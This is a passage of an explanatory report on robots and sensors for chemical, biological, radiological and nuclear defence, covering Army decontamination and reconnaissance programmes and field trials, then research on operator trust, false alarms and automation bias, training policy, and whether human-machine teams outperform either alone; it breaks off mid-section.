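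The system would first rinse the vehicle with water and map the contamination on it. It would then apply decontaminant, ideally only where the map shows a need, rinse again, and check the result with detectors already in service. The Army also wants to use it on buildings and terrain.

The map is meant to save decontaminant by letting the robot treat only the mapped patches. If the map misses a contaminated patch, the robot will leave it behind unless the rinsing removes it or the final check finds it. A crew that washes the whole vehicle may clean such a patch without noticing it.

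The final check can also miss contamination. Suppose the robot tests 50 spots on a washed truck, each with a 1% chance of still being contaminated, and the detector has a 95% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate per test. If every spot reads clear and the spots are independent, the truck still has about a 2.5% chance of carrying contamination on at least one of them. Washing may leave only traces, which are harder to detect. If the hit rate for those traces is 50%, the chance rises to about 22%. A commander would need to know which figure applies before letting the crew unmask inside.

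Officials showed a version of the system at a demonstration in May 2023, but an excerpt from Army Chemical Review on the Protection Professional Bulletin website described the programme as still in early science and technology work. In 2026 the Army was still asking companies to state whether their machines were fully autonomous, kept an operator in the loop or ran by remote control. The labour saving is therefore still a target, and it will depend on how autonomous the robots are, because a squad will soon run out of soldiers if every robot needs its own operator.

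In a fair test, a platoon with hoses and a squad with robots would decontaminate the same number of vehicles. Testers would record how long each unit took, how much water and decontaminant it used, and how much contamination remained. They would also have to count the people who maintain the robots and the time spent washing the robots.

### The Stryker reconnaissance vehicle

The longest public record of a CBRN crew and its machines concerns the Stryker Nuclear Biological Chemical Reconnaissance Vehicle, an armoured vehicle with a crew of four. The original version carried detectors for all CBRN hazards, a ground sampler, and markers to drop beside contaminated areas. The crew had to drive into the hazard to survey it, so filtered air at slightly raised pressure kept contamination out of the cabin.

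The Army ran the first operational test in 2006 and 2007. DOT&E reported in its 2008 entry *Stryker* that a platoon of three vehicles could monitor an area and check a route for chemical hazards, because the vehicles' sensor coverage overlapped and one could detect what another missed. Single vehicles were not effective, and even the full platoon failed when it had to search a whole area.

Sending several vehicles over the same route can find more hazards than sending one. If each vehicle finds 60% of the hazards and their misses are unrelated, two will find 84% and three about 94%. The real gain would be smaller, since identical sensors tend to miss the same things.

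By the time of the report, the Army had expanded its plans from 39 vehicles to 355. Its heavy brigades were to have platoons of only two vehicles, so the result for three vehicles did not show that these platoons would work. The vehicle was also unreliable, and needed ten times as much unscheduled maintenance as the Army's requirement allowed. Driving off-road easily damaged the ground sampler or knocked it out of alignment.

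In 2018 the Army began a sensor upgrade for its nuclear, biological and chemical reconnaissance vehicle, meant to keep the vehicle out of the hazard. DOT&E's *Nuclear Biological Chemical Reconnaissance Vehicle Sensor Suite Upgrade (NBCRV SSU)* lists the equipment in the first version of the upgrade.

| Equipment | What it detects | What the crew can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Improved Mobile Chemical Agent Detector | Chemical vapour at a distance | Check the ground ahead before driving into it |
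| JCAD | Chemical vapour just outside the vehicle | Find out whether the vapour has reached them |
| Compact Stand-off Detection System | Clouds of particles that could carry a biological agent | Decide where to send a drone |
| Drone with a biological sensor | Biological agents inside the cloud | Collect a sample for other equipment to identify |
| VIPER radiation detector | Radiation at the vehicle | Get a warning without leaving the cabin |
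| MERLIN radiation imager | Radioactive sources at a distance | Identify a source without entering the radiation zone |

*Stryking a Path Forward with Sensor Suite Upgrades* (Nino, 2025) describes a crew that controls its sensors and two drones from a single application and reports to headquarters. The CBRN officer advises the commander, who decides whether the crew should put on protective gear, keep going or change route. Because soldiers who used to drive through the contamination now run a small network of machines, the programme had to develop new training.

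### What the new design left out

The first version of the upgrade also removed three of the old vehicle's capabilities, according to DOT&E's *Stryker Nuclear Biological Chemical Reconnaissance Vehicle (NBCRV) Sensor Suite Upgrade (SSU)*, an entry based on work up to 2022. The crew could no longer detect and identify chemical agent on the road surface while driving, take a physical sample from inside the protected cabin, or put physical markers around contaminated ground.

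The first loss matters because the vapour sensors can miss a liquid on the road. The programme had tried a new surface detector, but it performed poorly against agents in a test chamber and against simulants on the move. The manager dropped it and planned to use a different sensor in the next version.

If the crew can't take samples from inside the cabin, someone may have to get out in a protective suit to collect material for the laboratory. The drone can collect biological samples from the air, but these don't replace a sample of liquid from the ground.

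Crews would mark contamination on the Army's digital map instead of placing signs on the ground. This is safer, and the warnings can be shared faster, but they reach only people who can see the map. DOT&E pointed out that the change would leave out soldiers on foot, allies with different mapping systems and civilians.

These losses might be worth accepting if the new equipment found hazards sooner and from further away. DOT&E therefore suggested testing the old and new vehicles side by side. It also wanted fixes for faults in both radiation sensors and for drone batteries that cut flights short. The design included a towed ground robot with the same sensors as the Stryker, but the programme had so few complete sets that it needed a backup plan in case the two meant for operational testing broke down.

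The Army held an operational demonstration in September 2023, and soldiers of the 7th Infantry Division trained with the drones in Utah the following August. The Army held another event to collect soldiers' comments in September 2024. It then decided to make no new investment in the Stryker after fiscal year 2026, and DOT&E stopped overseeing the upgrade in July 2025. DOT&E's closing entry includes no results from the demonstration and no mention of a side-by-side test.

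The Army has not yet chosen a vehicle, but work on the sensors continues. The programme is reconsidering which sensors to include and plans to test them as a set that could go on different vehicles. Sampling from inside a sealed cabin depends on the design of the cabin as well as the sensor, so this function may have to wait until the Army chooses a vehicle.

### An Austrian robot in a power station

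The American accounts give little detail about what operators do minute by minute. Schwaiger, Muster and colleagues (2024) give much more detail in *UGV-CBRN* about the tracked ground robot they built to support the Austrian armed forces. They tested it at the disused Zwentendorf nuclear power plant during the 2023 European Robotics Hackathon, and at a military training site in Eggendorf.

In a production hall, the team hid a radioactive source under a pile of bricks. In the power station's corridors, the robot had to map narrow passages and rooms. Outdoors, an operator drove the robot around an unshielded source, much as a person searching on foot would walk around it.

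The robot builds its map with lidar and records where it took each radiation count. Software then estimates the radiation at places the robot has not visited, assuming that nearby places have similar readings. For each point on the map, it calculates a best estimate and its uncertainty.

Indoors, the robot could explore by itself. To get it through doors, the team had to reduce the software's safety margin around it to 5 centimetres, which made collisions more likely. If the robot came too close to an obstacle, it backed up 30 centimetres and planned a new route, and after three failed attempts it gave up. The operator could take over at any time. If the robot lost contact, it drove back to its starting point.

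The operator had more to do when the robot touched anything. To sample a powder in the hall, the arm carried out four programmed movements: fetching the probe, wiping the floor, moving the sample over the chemical analyser and putting it in the tray. The operator started each movement and corrected the arm's position after the first two. The programmers had planned the movements so that the sample never passed over the robot's body, which it could have contaminated.

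Closing a valve was mostly manual, because valves and their surroundings vary. The operator positioned the gripper, closed it and rotated it. But the gripper was a prototype made of material too weak to turn the valve, so the trial demonstrated the movement without stopping a leak.

The operator also had to line up the radiation map with the map of the building. In the hall, the radiation map showed the bricks blocking part of the radiation. Outdoors, bright light disturbed the lidar, the geometric map broke into fragments, and the single source appeared as a dumbbell-shaped peak. Someone who saw only the radiation map might have sent a team to look for two sources, but an operator who had watched the geometric map break up would have had reason to doubt the radiation map.

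Schwaiger and colleagues demonstrated each ability but did not report how long the tasks took or how often they failed. They also did not compare the robot with a human team in protective suits. Their results show which tasks the robot could attempt and where it needed help, but not whether it would save time in an emergency.

### An hour at the controls

Chiou and colleagues describe operating robots that have no autonomy. They trained as operators during a five-day exercise in Karlsruhe run by Kerntechnische Hilfsdienst (KHG), the German nuclear industry's emergency response organisation. KHG's staff drive every robot by remote control from a truck with filtered air.

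The main robot, Telemax, had four cameras and a jointed arm. A smaller robot always followed it so that Telemax's operator could see it from outside. Each robot had its own operator, so one job took two people.

In the warm-up, trainees drove Telemax out of a crowded warehouse and into a dim tent, where they stacked six small wooden pieces into a slide and released a steel ball at the top. The second mission was closer to a real accident. The operator had to pull open a door with a wire loop while reversing the robot, drive up a steep ramp at the threshold, find a battery-sized object on the floor and lock it in a shielded container. The operator then had to drive the robot back out the same way and close the door.

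Three trainees each did this once, taking about 65 minutes on average. Two of them needed a safety spotter standing near the robot to talk them through getting it out. In a real accident, radiation might have prevented anyone from standing there.

Three runs by trainees are too few to estimate a failure rate, and KHG's professionals would presumably have done better. Chiou and colleagues also relied on notes, photographs and informal conversations to avoid disturbing the exercise. Their explanation of the difficulty is still convincing. The operators had to work out where the robot was from narrow, delayed and sometimes poorly lit camera images while controlling an arm with many joints. As they tired, they made more unnecessary movements.

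Better cameras would help with the first problem but not the second. Chiou and colleagues therefore recommend variable autonomy, in which control can switch between the operator and the robot's software during a mission. The robot might drive itself down an empty corridor while the operator studies the next room, then hand back control for delicate work with the gripper. They suggest that emergency services would accept variable autonomy more easily than full autonomy, although only controlled comparisons can show whether it performs better. KHG's staff wanted any automation to be introduced gradually, and above all wanted simple, reliable robots.

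The exercise also raises the question of whether the Stryker's four-person crew could run all its robots. If every machine needs its own operator, two drones and a towed ground robot would occupy three of the crew, leaving the fourth to drive, watch the other sensors and report to headquarters. Machines that mostly run themselves would ease the problem. Using only one machine at a time would also help, but the vehicle would cover less ground.

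### Which units should have the robots

American chemical officers disagree about how to organise the people who would run these machines. Lieutenant Colonel Bryan Flood argued in the Army journal *Military Review* in July 2025 that the Engineer Corps should absorb the Chemical Corps. Colonel James Harwell replied in the November–December 2026 issue with a plan to keep chemical units and rebuild them around autonomous systems. Mauroni (2026), in *Modernizing the Chemical Corps with Autonomous Capabilities*, supports part of Harwell's plan and rejects Flood's proposal outright.

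Merging the chemical branch with the engineers has some practical logic, although Mauroni calls Flood's article poorly written and better ignored. Engineers already clear routes and mark dangerous ground, and one unit could maintain robots for both jobs. The main risk is that specialist advice would suffer. Engineers could learn to fly a drone with a chemical detector, but someone would still have to judge whether its alarm meant a nerve agent, a burst tank wagon or exhaust. If chemical officers became a small specialty within a larger branch, fewer of them might get enough practice to make that judgement.

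Mauroni notes that the Army has deliberately cut the number of active-duty chemical units. At the corps's anniversary in June 2026, Major General Christopher Beck said that CBRN hazards mattered more to the whole Army in large-scale combat than ever before (DVIDS, *One team, one regiment*, 2026), but a speech at the corps's own celebration is weak evidence of the Army's priorities.

The first part of Harwell's two-part plan would move chemical brigades and battalions out of the 20th CBRNE Command, a specialist headquarters that also covers explosives, and into the corps and divisions that fight. Many chemical units belonged to corps and divisions until 2004. Harwell argues that commanders who borrow a chemical unit only for an operation have little experience with it, call on it too late and use it too little. Units that belonged to a division would join its training and exercises.

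The second part would make autonomous systems and AI decision support the main equipment of these units. Harwell expects robots to stay in contaminated areas for long periods, and large numbers of cheap ones to form dense sensor networks over wide fronts. Faster analysis would shorten the time between detection and decision. Harwell also expects decision-support software to reduce the need to spread staffs out and to cut their radio emissions. (The journal's editors changed "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" throughout to comply with an executive order, which Mauroni thinks was unnecessary.)

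The Stryker test, in which three vehicles succeeded where one did not, gives some support to the case for large numbers. But more detectors also produce more false alarms, and a dense network needs software or people to sort them out. Cheap drones that constantly report their readings could also restore some of the radio traffic that Harwell hopes to remove. Above all, the plan relies on one person running many machines, but KHG needed two operators for one job, and the SkyRaider's ability to search by itself is still in development.

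Mauroni objects mainly to Harwell's account of the threat. Harwell cites an AI model that identified more than two thousand toxic substances, but Mauroni dismisses this as a poor guide to what American forces would face in a large war. Army leaders who already doubt that CBRN defence matters would have little reason to approve such a radical change. Harwell acknowledges the risk. The objection could stop the Army from paying for the robots, even though it doesn't show that they would fail.

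Mauroni finds the first part of the plan sensible but hard to carry out. The officials who control the Army's organisation would have to agree, and there are few full-time units to move. Mason (2026), in *CBRN forces provide essential capabilities*, notes that the active Army has only one chemical brigade, so it could not give one to each of its corps. Most of the other chemical units are in the Reserve and National Guard. Their soldiers usually train for one weekend a month and two weeks a year, which leaves little time both to learn to operate a fleet of robots and to join a division's exercises.

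## When operators follow, ignore or overrule the machine

Soldiers in any unit that receives the robots will have to decide how far to trust them. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) follows the researchers John Lee and Katrina See in defining trust as the attitude that a machine or a colleague will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's actual reliability at a particular task in particular conditions.

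Calibrated trust therefore depends on where and when a detector is used. Operators should trust the same JCAD less aboard ship than on land, and more in a week when intelligence points to an attack.

Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Suppose the software's plot shows the gas moving north from the freight yard, but the mechanic's report records a wind blowing south. A chemical officer who has read the report and still warns only the northern units shows automation bias. If the report never arrived, warning only those units is a reasonable mistake. The bias can also lead to inaction, as when an officer sees soldiers coughing and rubbing their eyes but does nothing because the detector is silent.

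Disuse, the opposite error, is neglecting a machine that would have helped. The soldiers who switched off their alarms in 1991 had good reason to doubt any single alert, but they gave up their earliest warning of a real attack. Ignoring a detector with a flat battery and picking up another is not disuse, because the distrust is justified.

### Acting on an alarm and relaxing without one

Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting on an alarm and "reliance" to mean relaxing when there is none. False alarms reduce compliance, so after a week of them soldiers take longer to mask. Reliance falls when a detector misses a real hazard. If it missed a known chemical spill, its crew will keep testing the air by hand and may stay masked when they could have rested.

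The distinction helps a chemical officer find the cause of a problem. If soldiers are slow to mask, the officer should look at the false alarms. If they refuse to unmask after an all-clear, the officer should ask what the detector has missed.

The two habits are not fully independent, however. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students a tracking task and an imperfect aid that monitored a second task for them. Misses seemed to affect only reliance. False alarms damaged both habits and harmed overall performance more than misses did. If a manufacturer lowers a detector's threshold to catch more hazards, soldiers may therefore stop trusting it both when it sounds and when it stays silent. The students were in no danger, though, and people who fear nerve gas may tolerate more false alarms.

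### A robot that scouts buildings

The experiments that most closely resemble a CBRN decision come from the University of Southern California and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. A participant searches a simulated foreign town with a robot that enters each building first. The robot carries a microphone, a camera that can detect gunmen, and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The robot's assessment of the building as safe or dangerous then appears on the screen, and the participant decides whether to put on protective gear.

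The gear always works, but it takes 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off. A participant who enters a dangerous building without it dies in the game and has to search the whole town again.

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reported an experiment with 160 people recruited online in the United States, of whom 140 gave complete data. Only one was serving in the military. Each participant searched eight buildings in each of three missions, always with the same version of the robot.

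About half the participants had a robot that was always right. The rest had one with a faulty camera, so it sometimes declared a building safe when gunmen were inside. This robot was wrong about one building in six (one in five, according to later papers from the project), but it never gave a false alarm. Some participants saw only the robot's verdict, while others also saw either its confidence as a percentage or a description of what its three sensors had detected.

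| Robot | Message | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Verdict only | 4.31 | 74% | 72% | 52% |
| Faulty | Verdict and confidence | 6.15 | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| Faulty | Verdict and sensor readings | 6.07 | 82% | 87% | 94% |
| Always right | Verdict only | 6.39 | 93% | 93% | 77% |
| Always right | Verdict and confidence | 6.18 | 88% | 88% | 95% |
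| Always right | Verdict and sensor readings | 6.57 | 93% | 93% | 92% |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly improved trust, decision accuracy and mission success. They did not significantly change how often people followed the robot's advice. The gain came mostly from people choosing better which advice to reject. People who saw only the robot's verdict rejected about a quarter of its advice, and most of the advice they rejected was correct.

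When the robot was always right, explanations made no statistically significant difference, although the share of completed missions was noticeably higher with them. Groups of 21 to 30 people may have been too small to separate a real effect from chance. Participants also rejected between 7% and 12% of the robot's correct advice. Wang and colleagues treat this as disuse, although participants could not have known that the robot would never fail.

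The percentage was useful because it fell when the robot was likely to be wrong. If the faulty camera showed an empty room while the microphone picked up hostile talk, the software lowered its confidence because the two conflicted. A chemical classifier may still report a high percentage for a substance missing from its library, which will mislead an operator who has learned to trust that figure.

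### Explanations that did not help

*Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) describes a 121-person pilot of an earlier version of the explanation, in which the robot reported on only its weapons sensor and camera. Participants who got these reports rated their own understanding of the robot at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for those who did not, but they did not complete more missions.

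A participant might well work out that the camera was broken, but that didn't help them tell whether the next "safe" building contained a gunman. The microphone did help, because it could detect the same danger in another way. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) gives a fuller account and compares the versions. With the faulty robot, people who got reports on two sensors completed 43% of their missions, while those who got reports on three completed 94%. These data apparently overlap with those in the table, so they are not independent confirmation.

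This suggests that a list of readings on a CBRN display helps only if it includes separate evidence about the hazard in question. For example, a chemical officer who doubts a vapour alarm gains little from seeing a normal radiation level beside it.

The fuller account also shows two weaknesses in the comparison. The team added the successful explanations in a second round of recruitment, so those participants may have differed from the earlier ones who saw only a verdict. All 18 people excluded for incomplete data had been in groups that received explanations. If struggling participants were more likely to drop out, the explanations would look more effective than they were. But the difference between 52% and 97% is probably too large for either weakness to explain fully.

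### Trainee officers and an unreliable robot

*Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) gave a harder version of the task to students at an American military academy. It reports 61 participants, though a later analysis of the data counts 53 cadets at West Point. Each cadet carried out eight missions of 15 buildings with a robot, and was told it was a new one each time. Every robot misjudged 3 of the 15 buildings.

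The cadets had ten minutes per mission. Putting the gear on and taking it off took 40 seconds, and meeting a threat without it lost them three minutes. Wearing the gear in every building would have used all ten minutes, so the cadets had to accept some of the "safe" verdicts.

When the cadets saw only the robot's verdict, they followed it 89.3% of the time and decided correctly 69% of the time. When they also saw the robot's confidence, they followed the verdict 78.9% of the time and decided correctly 85.1% of the time. Because the robot was wrong in exactly 20 of 100 cases, these averages allow a rough estimate of how often the cadets followed good and bad advice.

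| What the cadet did, per 100 decisions | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69 | 72 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 7 |
| Overruled correct advice | 11 | 8 |
| Overruled wrong advice | About 0 | 13 |

Cadets who saw only the robot's verdict overruled it about 11% of the time, almost always when it was right. They relied on the robot too much, but this was not automation bias in the strict sense, because they had no other evidence about the building. An order to "stay alert" would not have helped them, because they needed some sign of which verdicts to doubt.

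The percentage supplied that sign, and a cadet could have weighed it against the time penalties. Wearing the gear always added 40 seconds, while going without it added 180 if the building was dangerous. The gear was therefore worth wearing if the chance of danger was above 40 ÷ 180, or about 22%. A cadet told with 70% confidence that a building was safe should have put the gear on, because the robot was probably right but that still left a 30% chance of danger. Without the percentage, the cadet could not have made this comparison.

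The cadets' reported trust did not match their behaviour. They rated their trust in the robot that gave only verdicts at 2.99 out of 7, yet followed it almost nine times in ten. Trust in the robot that gave its confidence was higher, at 5.07, but they followed it less often. An army that surveys soldiers about their detectors could wrongly take a low trust score as proof that nobody is over-relying on them.

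Confidence percentages also made cadets worse at identifying which of the robot's parts needed repair. They were right 28% of the time after seeing percentages and 41% of the time after seeing only verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that cadets without percentages had to work out for themselves what was wrong. A crew that relies on the percentages may make better decisions for months, then miss a fault that makes the percentages unreliable.

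The team also varied the robot's appearance and messages. Cadets trusted a dog-like robot less than a wheeled one after the first mission, but the difference disappeared from the second mission onwards. Adding a message that acknowledged each mistake and promised to learn from it had no significant effect on any measure, perhaps because the cadets never saw the robot improve.

### A robot that learns

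*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) later used the same task with a robot that adjusted its judgement during one long mission, in which participants searched 45 buildings. One group saw only the robot's verdict, a second also saw the reason for it, and a third was also told what the software had changed after each result, or that it had changed nothing. The third group followed the advice more often and made more correct decisions than the others. Showing the reason alone did not produce these gains.

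The explanation increased reliance, and most of the improvement came from people accepting advice that they did not need the gear. The faulty robots in the 2016 and 2018 studies also erred by missing threats, so most of this research concerns whether people believe a "safe" verdict. It provides much less evidence about how they would treat a detector that gives false alarms every day.

Gurney and colleagues found that people judged the robot partly by their own results. The robot's mistakes followed a fixed script, yet participants rated it as more benevolent by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale for each extra correct decision they made. The comments that developers collect from soldiers after a field exercise may be skewed in the same way, with soldiers crediting a detector for a day that went well.

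Personality questionnaires were a poor guide to who would follow the robot. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, reanalysed three data sets from the project. In the 45-building mission, the robot made two deadly mistakes and three harmless ones, the first in the sixth building. People who followed its advice in the seventh building went on to follow it about 19 percentage points more often than those who did not. A standard questionnaire about trust in other people, written for research on online shopping, did not predict behaviour in two of the data sets. In the third, people with higher scores followed the robot less.

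An instructor could learn more from how a soldier responds to the first few alarms in a drill than from a questionnaire. However, those responses predict only whether the soldier will follow the machine. The robot was usually right, so following it was usually correct, and the data cannot show who would recognise when it was wrong.

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a related search in a 3D game at the University of Michigan, with an armoured robot in place of the protective gear. Participants adjust a trust slider after every house, which can show how trust changes after a single error. The 2016 averages could not show this.

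In all these games, participants entered the building and learned at once whether the robot had been right. In real CBRN defence, an operator may never find out whether an alarm was correct, and without that feedback people have little chance to calibrate their trust.

### Crying wolf

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to ignore or respond slowly to real alarms after many false ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, measured it in the laboratory. For about 90% of participants, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were real. The others responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

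Responding to alarms only as often as they prove real is a poor rule when missing a hazard could kill. If 10% of a detector's alarms are real, soldiers who follow this rule will put on their masks for about one alarm in ten, and therefore for only about one real attack in ten.

Evidence from real work is more encouraging. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, studied 495 warnings that two aircraft were getting too close, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or responded late. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

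Controllers can see why a false alert sounded by checking it against the aircraft on their screens. Soldiers cannot see most toxic vapours, so to check an alarm in a similar way they would need quick access to other evidence, such as a second detector or the knowledge that a generator has just started upwind.

Knowing why an aid makes errors can preserve trust in it even without such a check. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), people looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation made people trust the aid and rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted. Wang and colleagues compare such an explanation to an excuse, because it did not help people tell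 the aid's good answers from its bad ones.

If a headquarters tells its units that diesel exhaust set off the 0400 alarm, soldiers may keep putting on their masks at the next one. It would do better to also explain how it knows and what a real alarm would have looked like. Otherwise soldiers may learn to blame exhaust for every alarm near a vehicle, even though a chemical shell can land near vehicles as easily as anywhere else.

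The timing of errors also matters. Wang and colleagues cite search-and-rescue experiments by Munjal Desai's group in which early drops in a robot's reliability reduced trust much more than later ones. If that holds for detectors, sending a unit new equipment before the manufacturer has fixed its false alarms could cause lasting distrust, even if a software update fixes the problem a month later.

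### Judgement inside a protective suit

An operator wearing a mask still has to read the display, question the alarm and report. The mask narrows the view and muffles speech, and thick gloves make small keys and touchscreens hard to use. Heat also affects the operator's judgement.

Fine and Kobrick (1987), in *Effect of Heat and Chemical Protective Clothing on Cognitive Performance*, tested soldiers on desk-based military tasks for seven hours at a time. When the soldiers wore protective clothing in the heat, their performance began to fall markedly after four to five hours. By the end of the seventh hour, errors on tasks whose pace the researchers set had risen by 17% to 23%. Nearly all of the increase came from soldiers failing to respond.

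The soldiers did the map plotting at their own pace. Their output fell by about 40% after six hours, but their accuracy hardly changed. With the same drop, a chemical officer who normally plots ten attacks an hour would plot six. Those plots might be sound, but units in the other four hazard areas would still be waiting for a warning.

The results also suggest that people in protective suits are likely to miss a warning that appears silently and scrolls away, which makes JWARN's original lack of an audible alert more serious than it would be in an air-conditioned office. Software can keep each message on the screen until someone acknowledges it. A commander can also assign alarm checks to people in a filtered vehicle or shelter, where they can take their gloves off.

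Fatigue adds to the problem, since a headquarters under attack works through the night. Williamson and Feyer (2000) found that after 17 to 19 hours awake, people did at least as badly on some tests as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in many countries. They responded up to 50% more slowly on some tests.

None of these experiments measured whether hot or tired operators are more likely to accept a machine's output. It seems plausible, because checking a plot against the wind record takes more effort than accepting it. If so, ordering soldiers into full suits after a doubtful alarm will also make them worse at judging the next one several hours later.

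### Why rare attacks give no practice

Operators cannot learn judgement through repetition, as people do in most jobs, because chemical attacks are too rare. If a hazard is present in 1 hour out of 10,000, an operator who watches the detector from the earlier examples for eight hours a day would encounter one about every three and a half years. With about 100 false alarms in between, experience alone would teach the operator that alarms are false.

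Drills have to teach what soldiers don't learn from experience, but the usual drill covers only part of the job. If every alarm in an exercise means an attack, soldiers practise putting on their masks but not questioning the alarm. To teach them to overrule a machine, an instructor has to include false alarms with a cause they can find, detectors that stay silent in contaminated air, and hazard plots based on the wrong wind. The instructor then has to tell them afterwards what was real.

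Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice. They lost more at mental tasks that depended on accuracy than at physical tasks that depended on speed. A soldier who has not trained for a year may therefore still put on a mask fairly quickly but be much worse at deciding whether the alarm makes sense. Annual timed masking tests would not reveal this decline in judgement.

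### When training became optional

In 2025 the U.S. Army left individual and unit CBRN training to commanders' discretion. Task & Purpose's *Here is the training that the Army says is no longer mandatory* lists it with combat first aid, the law of war and several other subjects. CBRN specialists must still train, so the change affects soldiers in other jobs, such as mechanics, more directly than chemical officers.

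The U.S. Army's *Army streamlines training requirements to enhance warfighting readiness* (2025) presents the new regulation as a way to free small-unit leaders from administrative burdens so they can concentrate on training to fight. The announcement does not mention CBRN by name. It describes a cut in mandatory tasks from 24 to 17, whereas press reports give 27 to 16. According to Military Times' *Army slashes mandatory training requirements with regulation update* (2025), General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, had already told commanders to drop anything that did not add to war fighting.

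Command Sergeant Major Chris Mullinax, a senior enlisted soldier in the Army's training department, told reporters that not every organisation needs every task at any given time. He conceded that soldiers had probably been completing mandatory courses in their own time. According to Jahrsdoerfer, some officials make a different argument, about better equipment.

The Army's approach is defensible, because a yearly requirement that soldiers rush through to satisfy a checklist may teach them little about judging alarms. A commander whose brigade faces chemical weapons can still order weeks of realistic training, and now has more time for it.

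But a commander has to recognise the need early enough. Edwards notes in *Integrating CBRN Training for Medical Units* that most units have few CBRN specialists to point it out. Gulliford argues that soldiers can relearn how to run a detector shortly before they deploy, but learning when to disbelieve its readings is harder, because they need to have seen it go wrong in several ways.

As a unit depends more on automatic detectors and warnings, its people make fewer decisions themselves and are less prepared when the machine fails. Military Times called it curious that the Army had made CBRN training optional while seeking robots for decontamination. The two policies are compatible only if someone in the unit can still recognise when a robot has missed a contaminated patch.

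Nobody has published figures on how the change has affected soldiers' skills. Task & Purpose reports that the Army has no office dedicated to tracking the effects, and that Mullinax expects commanders to manage them by talking with one another. The Army could measure the effects by giving the same exercise to units that kept the training and units that dropped it. Testers would need to time how fast soldiers put on their masks, and count how many false alarms they correctly explain and how many real alarms they wrongly dismiss.

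## Whether people and machines together outperform either alone

Giving the same exercise to units with and without regular training would show how much skill soldiers lose without it, but not whether a skilled operator improves on the machine's answers. When the machine is usually right, the operator has few errors to correct and many more opportunities to change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Augmentation, synergy and three arms

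A human-machine team shows augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. Testing for both requires a trial with three arms, in which people alone, the machine alone and the two together work on the same cases. Comparing the team with the machine alone shows whether the people added anything, and comparing it with the people alone shows what the machine added.

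If doctrine requires a person to decide, the only choice is whether to give that person a machine, so it is enough to test for augmentation, meaning that the person performs better with the machine than without it. An army deciding whether to remove the human approval step from its warnings has to test for synergy, meaning that the person and machine together outperform either one alone.

Suppose software correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 alarms as real or false, and a chemical officer working alone correctly classifies 800. When the officer reviews the software's answers, he or she corrects 60 of its 100 errors but overturns 90 of its right answers, so the team gets 870 right. A headquarters that compared only the officer's results with and without the software would see a gain of 70, but would miss that the software alone got 30 more right than the team.

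The calculation is the same for any review of this kind:

team's score = machine's score + errors corrected − right answers overturned

The team beats the machine alone only if the officer corrects more errors than he or she introduces. An officer who corrects 60 errors must therefore overturn fewer than 60 of the machine's 900 right answers, or fewer than one in 15. The team still beats the officer alone if the officer overturns fewer than 160 of those right answers.

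Better software makes this harder. In the table, the officer always corrects 60% of the software's errors and overturns 10% of its right answers.

| Right answers by the software alone | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Right answers by the team | Break-even point for overturned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 840 | 120 (15%) |
| 900 | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 870 | 60 (6.7%) |
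| 990 | 6 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 897 | 6 (0.6%) |

The officer behaves the same way with all three programs, but improves the results of the weakest and worsens those of the other two. To keep improving results as software gets better, officers have to overrule it less often and for better reasons, such as a wind record that contradicts the plot.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a general version of the rule. It applies when the person forms an independent judgement before seeing the machine's, and never changes an answer that both agree on. The team then beats both members only if the person is right more often than wrong when they keep their own answer against the machine's, and the machine is right more often than wrong when the person gives way to it. If the machine is the more accurate of the two, the first condition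 is enough.

Counting right answers treats all errors as equally bad, but in CBRN defence they are not. Suppose, as before, that a missed warning does 50 times as much harm as a false one. If the 60 errors the officer corrected were all missed hazards, and the 90 new errors were all false warnings, the review prevented as much harm as 3,000 false warnings would do and added the harm of 90. The team would be far better than the software despite its lower score. If the 60 corrected errors were false warnings, wrongly dismissing two real hazards would do as much harm as 100 false warnings, which would outweigh all 60 corrections.

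### What 106 experiments found

The largest body of evidence comes from outside CBRN defence. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Hedges' g divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of the scores, so that researchers can compare results from different tests. On average, teams did better than people alone, a result called augmentation, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team outperformed about 74% of people working alone. But on average there was no synergy, because teams did worse than the better of the person or machine working alone, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

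The average conceals large differences between conditions:

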